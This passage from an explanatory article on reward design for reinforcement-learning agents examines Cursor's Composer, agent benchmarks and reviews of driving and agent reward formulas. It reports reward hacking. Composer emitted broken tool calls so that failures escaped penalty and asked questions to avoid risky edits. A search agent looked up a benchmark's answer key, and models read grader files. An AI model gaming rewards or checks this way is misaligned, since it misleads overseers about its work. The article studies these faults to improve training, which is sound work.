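In successful attempts, a flag lowers the reward by far more than a misleading command could raise it, but failed attempts leave a loophole. If repetition leads the judge to mark a stage complete, flagged steps in that stage score −1.0, which is better than the −1.2 for honest steps in a stage that the judge rejects. Wang and colleagues use the stage verdicts and the checks only in groups where every attempt fails or at least 75% succeed, so the loophole matters most on tasks that the agent can't yet do.

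They tested the checks by training a 9-billion-parameter model on software repair for 30 steps, with and without them. With the checks, the agent solved 56.0% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Without them, it solved 49.4% and made 18.7% more tool calls, and its repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model. The 6.6-point difference in problems solved is about two standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs.

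The full version produced almost none of the flagged behaviour. That alone would be weak evidence, because an agent could switch to useless actions that no check covers. The higher repair score is stronger evidence because it depends on whether the repaired software passes its tests.

### Failures that vanished from the data

Cursor makes an AI code editor and trains its coding model, Composer, partly on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. A new version can be ready in about five hours.

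Cursor's training code for Composer at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

Training can produce the broken calls even if the model doesn't plan them, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Suppose a good result earns +1 and a bad one −1, and the agent succeeds at 10% of a certain type of task. Its real attempts then average −0.8. A discarded attempt doesn't change the model, so it has the same effect as a reward of 0. Training makes the real attempts less likely, and because probabilities must add up to 1, other responses become more likely, including broken calls. On tasks where the agent usually succeeds, training makes real attempts more likely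 and broken calls less likely.

Comparing several attempts at the same task would weaken this effect, because the honest attempts would then have an average advantage of zero. But a live request probably gets only one attempt, so there is nothing to compare it with.

Zhang and colleagues also leave out attempts spoiled by an infrastructure failure, such as an environment that doesn't start. But attempts that run out of time, turns or tokens stay in the data with a reduced or zero reward. This distinction matters because an agent can learn to cause any failure within its control.

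### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. During training, it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. If a good edit scores +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, an edit with probability p of being good scores 2p − 1 on average. Asking therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below 50%.

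Cursor wanted the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward function meant "the incentive never reverses", so questions kept replacing edits and the editing rate fell steeply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate, but does not say how. One option would be a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.2, asking would score higher than editing only when p is below 40%. The wolf that ran into a boulder had a similar escape, although it received a small penalty for using it.

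Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make hacking harder to get away with, because a user who wanted working code will notice cheating that would earn a higher score in a simulation. That is plausible, but neither incident supports it well. The data filter removed the broken calls before users' reactions to them could affect training, and the team credits monitoring with revealing the excess questions.

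In a comparison between groups of users, the trained model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses were 10.3% faster. However, a model can raise the share of edits that stay by avoiding risky ones, so interpreting that share also requires the editing rate.

### A penalty that flattens with effort

Cursor's research team describes the reward for a later model in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It includes a penalty on effort:

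C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here k and q set the shape of the curve, and x measures effort as a weighted combination of token counts (thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and the final message), the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The penalty always rises with effort, but each extra unit of effort adds less to it than the one before.

For example, if k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty for effort x is C(x) = 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The penalty is then 2 for an effort of 3 and 18 for an effort of 99. A linear penalty that gives 2 for the small task would give 66 for the large one. Three more units of effort add 2 to the penalty at the start of a task, but only 0.3 when the agent has already used 96. The team reasoned that users notice extra effort more on a quick task than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls.

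The choice of q also determines whether the penalty has an upper limit. As q approaches 1, the curve becomes logarithmic, like FrogNano's penalty on long attempts. When q is above 1, the penalty levels off at 1/(k(q − 1)). With k = 1 and q = 2, for example, it never reaches 1. If the reward has no other terms, a success bonus larger than this limit times the penalty's weight ensures that every success scores higher than every failure. Agents still have an incentive to quit if failed attempts are also penalized, because the penalty rises fastest over the first steps and giving up immediately avoids the most penalty per step.

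Composer 2's training subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The team left out the division because it magnifies small differences between equally correct attempts, as described in the arithmetic section.

Division would also defeat much of the curve's purpose. If one pair of equally correct attempts has efforts of 3 and 4 and another has efforts of 99 and 100, the penalties on the illustrative curve differ by 0.47 in the first pair and 0.10 in the second. Without division, the advantages are ±0.24 and ±0.05, so the pressure to be brief is much weaker on the long task. Division makes them ±1 in both pairs, so the pressure is the same.

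The team reports that such penalties taught the model efficient habits, like making several tool calls in parallel. Parallel calls reduce the number of turns but not the number of calls, so the user gets the result sooner and the work still gets done.

The model also began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal and ignored its other tools. The comments may have appeared because the effort measure penalized text in a tool call less than thinking, so the model would lose less reward by reasoning inside a file. The team watched for unwanted habits during training and occasionally added new rewards to correct them. It also rewarded good coding style and communication, and penalized poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

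### What a comparison adds

Cursor's reports show that these problems occur in a commercial product and, for Composer 2, in a model with about a trillion parameters. They can't show how common the problems are, because Cursor published only incidents that it noticed and chose to disclose. Neither Cursor nor Zhang and colleagues describe a parallel run that kept the old reward, so it is hard to tell how much each fix helped.

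In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared training on the original and repaired versions of the terminal tasks that Zhang and colleagues later used. A language model generated the tasks. A second model audited them and judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% leaked the answer. The team repaired the faulty tasks where it could and trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on each version.

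| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| On unrepaired tasks | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| On repaired tasks | 65.6% | 29.6% |

The repair added 5.8 points on the first benchmark, about twice the standard error, and 2.3 on the second, about one standard error. These standard errors reflect only uncertainty in the evaluation, not variation between training runs. Training on the faulty tasks still produced most of the improvement, so weak tests made training less effective but did not prevent learning.

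*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models outside training on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts, such as reading the grader's own files. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, took such shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training. All of their later training differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any particular reward. Environment changes like the repairs in CodeWorld, such as restricting access, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without lowering task success.

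## What reviews of published reward functions find

Reports from training runs cover only the problems a team happened to notice. A reader can find other problems in a published formula without training an agent, by calculating the rewards for attempts whose ranking most people would agree on and checking whether the rewards give the same order. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and found serious flaws in nearly every reward they examined.

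### Nineteen driving papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They included every such paper they could find from the top robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected venues that specialize in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten to study more closely and wrote to the researchers for details the papers left out.

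They developed eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 studied closely gave a guarantee |
| Preference ordering | A worse attempt with a higher reward | 7 of 9 |
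| Indifference point | Too much tolerance for risk | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the agent behaves well | 8 of 8 |
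| Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the reward or task definition | 9 of 10 |

The totals differ because some papers or researchers didn't supply the details that a check needed.

### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

To check the preference ordering, Knox and colleagues compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less.)

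The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA is an extreme case. According to Knox and colleagues, the car earns 1 for each metre of progress and loses at most 0.00002 for collision damage. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route therefore earns about 500, while one that stays parked earns 0.

A larger success bonus wouldn't change this order, because neither car arrives. Checking the ranking condition from the arithmetic section wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it only compares successes with failures. A designer also has to compare different kinds of failure, especially when some do more damage than others.

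Partial credit can also distort comparisons between policies. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the share of the route it covers. A service that always drops its passengers halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out, though Knox and colleagues would rather use the second service.

### How much risk a reward accepts

Getting the order right isn't enough when the agent has to choose between a safe option and a gamble. The indifference point is the chance of success at which the expected reward is the same for trying and for stopping:

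p = (reward for stopping − reward for failing) / (reward for succeeding − reward for failing)

In an example from Knox and colleagues, a crash is worth −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. The indifference point is a success rate of 5/20, or 25%, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked even if almost three trips in four end in a crash.

One of the two rewards with the right order was for crossing intersections. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. A car that waits until a 20-second limit loses 1, so the indifference point is 9/11, or 82%, ignoring the short crossing time. The designers allowed 60 seconds at intersections with blocked views, where waiting loses 3 and the indifference point falls to 64%. The reward therefore tolerates twice as many crashes where views are blocked, only because the time limit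 is longer.

The other reward was the most cautious of the nine, but Knox and colleagues estimate that it would still score driving above not driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

Their worked calculation for this reward contains an error. The penalty for a collision at v metres per second is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), which is about 2,300 at the speed they assume, but their total includes only the 500 that applies at zero speed. Correcting this raises the indifference point from 82% to 96%. That still allows one crash in every 26 trips of 40 metres, so their conclusion holds.

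A realistic crash penalty might teach an untrained agent never to move, much as the wolf learned to run into a boulder. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the final reward reflects the risk that people would accept.

### Shaping and the habits it teaches

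Many of the driving rewards included terms for staying in the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking other cars. These habits usually go with good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

Knox and colleagues distinguish such terms, like a reward for staying in the centre of the lane, from real costs like fuel. If the weights are right, using more fuel to avoid a collision makes the whole trip better. But an agent that gives up safety to stay centred gains nothing the user wanted.

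The review closely studied eight papers that used reward shaping. None of them separated the shaping terms from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Most judged the trained agent by other measures and didn't report its total reward. Without that total, it is hard to tell whether a car that often crashed had learned badly or had learned what the reward encouraged.

The one mild loophole came from shaping. A racing agent failed to find the fastest line partly because its reward kept it in the centre of the track. To test for a loophole, Knox and colleagues recommend estimating the reward for an attempt that contains the bad habit, then for the same attempt changed only enough to remove the habit. If the attempt with the habit earns more, the reward function probably encourages it.

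Knox and colleagues suspect they found no blatant loopholes because designers had already removed them through tuning. All eight teams that described their process had trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. The resulting weights may suit only the algorithm, tasks and training length used during tuning. They also give that algorithm an unfair advantage in later comparisons. Knox and colleagues knew of no study that had measured these effects, so their claims about them rest on argument rather than measurements.

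They accept trial and error when a designer is tuning shaping terms that are separate from the true reward, or correcting the true reward after an agent's behaviour reveals something about the goal that the designer had overlooked.

### Four recent agent rewards

The same checks work on rewards for language-model agents. The four rewards below are handpicked and differ in design, so they can't show how common each fault is.

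*RetroAgent* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to plan how to make a molecule from purchasable chemicals. *WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains one to answer questions by searching the web, and *Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for questions about images. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use tools safely and refuse harmful requests.

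| Reward | A weak success | A strong failure | Is the order right? | Chance of success needed to justify a longer attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.5, with both length penalties at their highest | −1.0 | Yes, barring dozens of faulty turns | Any |
| He and colleagues | At most 0, for a correct answer over the length limit | 0, for a short wrong answer | No | 56% in the example below |
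| Agarwal and colleagues | 0, for top marks with one turn of 2,400 tokens | 2, for the least preferred attempt if it is short and well formatted | No | Depends on the other attempts |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.9, for a correct answer after repeated searches | 0, for a completely wrong answer | Yes, unless the agent makes two tool calls in one round | Any |

In the chemistry reward, a complete route earns 1 and a failed search gets −1. A successful agent can make 20 calls to the model that suggests reactions without penalty, then loses 0.02 for each further call. It also loses 0.02 for each level of route depth above 20. Each penalty is capped at 0.3. Routes can't be more than 30 reactions deep, so the depth penalty never exceeds 0.2, and the lowest reward for a success is 0.5. The penalty-free allowances also help with group normalization, because successes within both get the same reward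 regardless of small differences in length.

A third deduction takes off 0.05 for each turn with a tool error or no valid call, and it has no stated cap. A success with 41 such turns would score below an ordinary failure even without length penalties. Training allows 90 turns, so this could happen, though probably not often.

When Zhu and colleagues doubled both length penalties, first-attempt success fell from 53.3% to 48.3%, even though the lowest-scoring success would still have scored 0, well above a failure. A reward that ranks every success above every failure can therefore still penalize length too heavily. Removing either penalty lowered success to about 51%. These averages come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so chance differences in training may explain part of the gaps.

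He et al. multiply the score for an answer by a factor α each time the agent submits one. They then deduct between 0 and 1 for output above an expected length, and the full 1 above a hard limit. With α = 0.9, a correct first answer over the hard limit gets −0.1, while a short wrong answer gets 0. If an agent can either stop now with a wrong answer or continue to halfway between the two lengths, continuing is worthwhile only with at least a 56% chance of success. The maximum deduction is as large as the highest possible reward for an answer. Halving the deduction would leave a correct first answer with at least 0.4.

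During this training, the agent's typical number of tool calls per question fell from about ten to between five and eight. He and colleagues say the agent learned to use tools more sparingly "without hard-coded constraints", but the deduction for long output is an obvious possible cause.

Agarwal and colleagues have a language model compare four attempts at each task in pairs. An attempt earns 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie, plus up to 2 for correct formatting. A turn longer than 400 tokens reduces the reward by (L − 400)/400, where L is the turn's length in tokens. A turn of 2,400 tokens therefore loses 5, the most an attempt can earn from comparisons and formatting together. The formula doesn't cap the deduction, but a limit of 5,000 tokens per response keeps it to 11.5 per turn. They don't say how the deductions for several turns combine.

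Even a moderately long turn can change which attempt scores higher. In one published example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. An attempt that found and read a relevant file earned 2.5 from the comparisons, and one that refused the request earned 2.0. If the helpful attempt had included a turn of more than 600 tokens, the refusal would have scored higher, assuming equal formatting scores.

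After training, one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, refused 23% of harmless tasks on one benchmark, up from 13%. On another, it completed 85% of harmless tasks, up from 44%, and no longer got stuck in long reasoning. There was no run without the length penalty, so its effects can't be separated from those of the other reward terms. Capping the penalty would keep some pressure to be brief, as would a penalty that grows more slowly as effort increases, like Composer 2's.

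Tang and colleagues start with a judge's score between 0 and 1. They add 0.1 for a fully correct answer that the agent reached without a forced instruction to use a tool. They deduct 0.1 each for stopping after fewer than three tool calls, using up a turn's token budget, looping over stock phrases and repeating a search. The first three deductions apply only to unsuccessful attempts. The total can't fall below zero, and making two tool calls in one round sets it to zero.

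The floor ensures that breaking the one-call rule never scores higher than following it, but it also cancels every deduction when the judge gives 0. An agent that quits after two searches with a completely wrong answer gets the same reward as one that kept searching and was equally wrong, so the penalty for stopping early has no effect where it seems most needed. Giving attempts that break the rule −0.5 would keep them below all others without a floor, because the lowest possible reward for other attempts would be −0.4.

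The reward also has a missing attribute, since nothing in it discourages the agent from looking up the answer key. In one training attempt with 75 tool calls, a search for the image's address returned a page about a public benchmark. The agent then looked for the question and its answer on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites that host code and datasets. It later found the right hotel through an image search and answered correctly. The deduction for repeated searches is also the same for one repeat as for thirty.

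Of the four teams, only Zhu and colleagues report how changing the penalties affected the agent. The others tested other parts of their methods, such as the pairwise judge or the option to resubmit an answer. Zhu and colleagues compared penalties on the same 190 molecules they used for a main result, so that result may be slightly too favourable if they chose the reward by those scores. Their second benchmark, with 1,000 other molecules, is a better test because they didn't use it to compare penalties.

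### The case for fewer terms

Every added term gives an agent something else to exploit. In these four rewards, all the ordering faults come from terms added to the success reward. Terms can also interfere with each other, as the floor and the penalties do in the image-search reward. A simpler reward has fewer weights to tune and is easier to check by hand.

However, an agent can learn slowly when it is rewarded only for success. In *Look Back to Reason Forward*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) train an agent that reads a long document in pieces and keeps notes. They add rewards along the way, such as the change in how much of the correct answer the notes contain. Like a potential, this term gives no net reward for deleting a fact and writing it down again.

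An agent needs such help less the more often it already succeeds. The chemistry agent got no credit for incomplete routes, but it solved about 30% of its training tasks at the start. If every attempt had a 30% chance of success, only 6% of groups of eight attempts would fail entirely. The real share is higher because some molecules are harder than others. The case for step scores is much stronger at the 1% success rate in the first section, where nearly every group fails.

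Rewarding only success also gives the agent no reason to avoid waste. With the depth penalty, the chemistry agent found a shorter route than the reference for 38 of the 190 molecules on average, compared with 31 without it. The first terms to remove are therefore those that neither measure something the user wants to limit nor help an agent that rarely succeeds. If step scores help only early in training, the designer can phase them out.

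### Checking a reward before and during training

The first six checks need only arithmetic, so a designer can do them before paying for any training.

1. List the outcomes that matter to the user and put them in the same unit if possible. Knox and colleagues suggest money. If a finished task is worth $2 and a step costs one cent, λ/B should be 0.005. Label every other term as shaping, and make sure that no two terms measure the same outcome.
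2. Describe several attempts and rank them by hand before calculating their rewards. Include a quick success, the slowest acceptable success, a near miss, a long failure, an immediate stop and the most harmful thing the agent could do.
3. Calculate the reward for each attempt, using the highest penalties that the caps and step limits allow. If the order differs from the ranking by hand, change the terms or weights. Check the order among failures separately, since raising B can't correct it.
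4. Calculate the indifference point for continuing instead of stopping. Compare it with the lowest chance of success at which the user would want the agent to continue, and with the agent's current success rate. If the current rate is below the indifference point, the agent may learn to quit before it learns the task.
5. Make small changes to one attempt, such as adding an easy step, merging two steps, skipping a check or refusing the task. If a change raises the reward without making the attempt better, the agent has something to exploit.
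6. Calculate the advantages for a group in which every attempt succeeds and one in which every attempt fails. If length alone determines them, stop dividing by the standard deviation or discard those groups, as FrogNano's training code does.
7. Run the untrained agent on a sample of tasks. Count the groups that fail entirely, to see whether step scores are necessary, and have a person check some of the judge's verdicts.
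8. During training, record each term separately, along with the number of steps, refusals and early stops. Measure success with a second judge that doesn't affect the reward.
9. When a strange habit appears, apply the loophole test with correct verdicts and step scores, to see whether the formula or the judge needs fixing.
10. Change the reward only to measure the goal better or to adjust a shaping term, then repeat checks 2 to 6. Continue a second run with the old reward from the same saved model to see what the change did, and keep some tasks out of the tuning for a final test.
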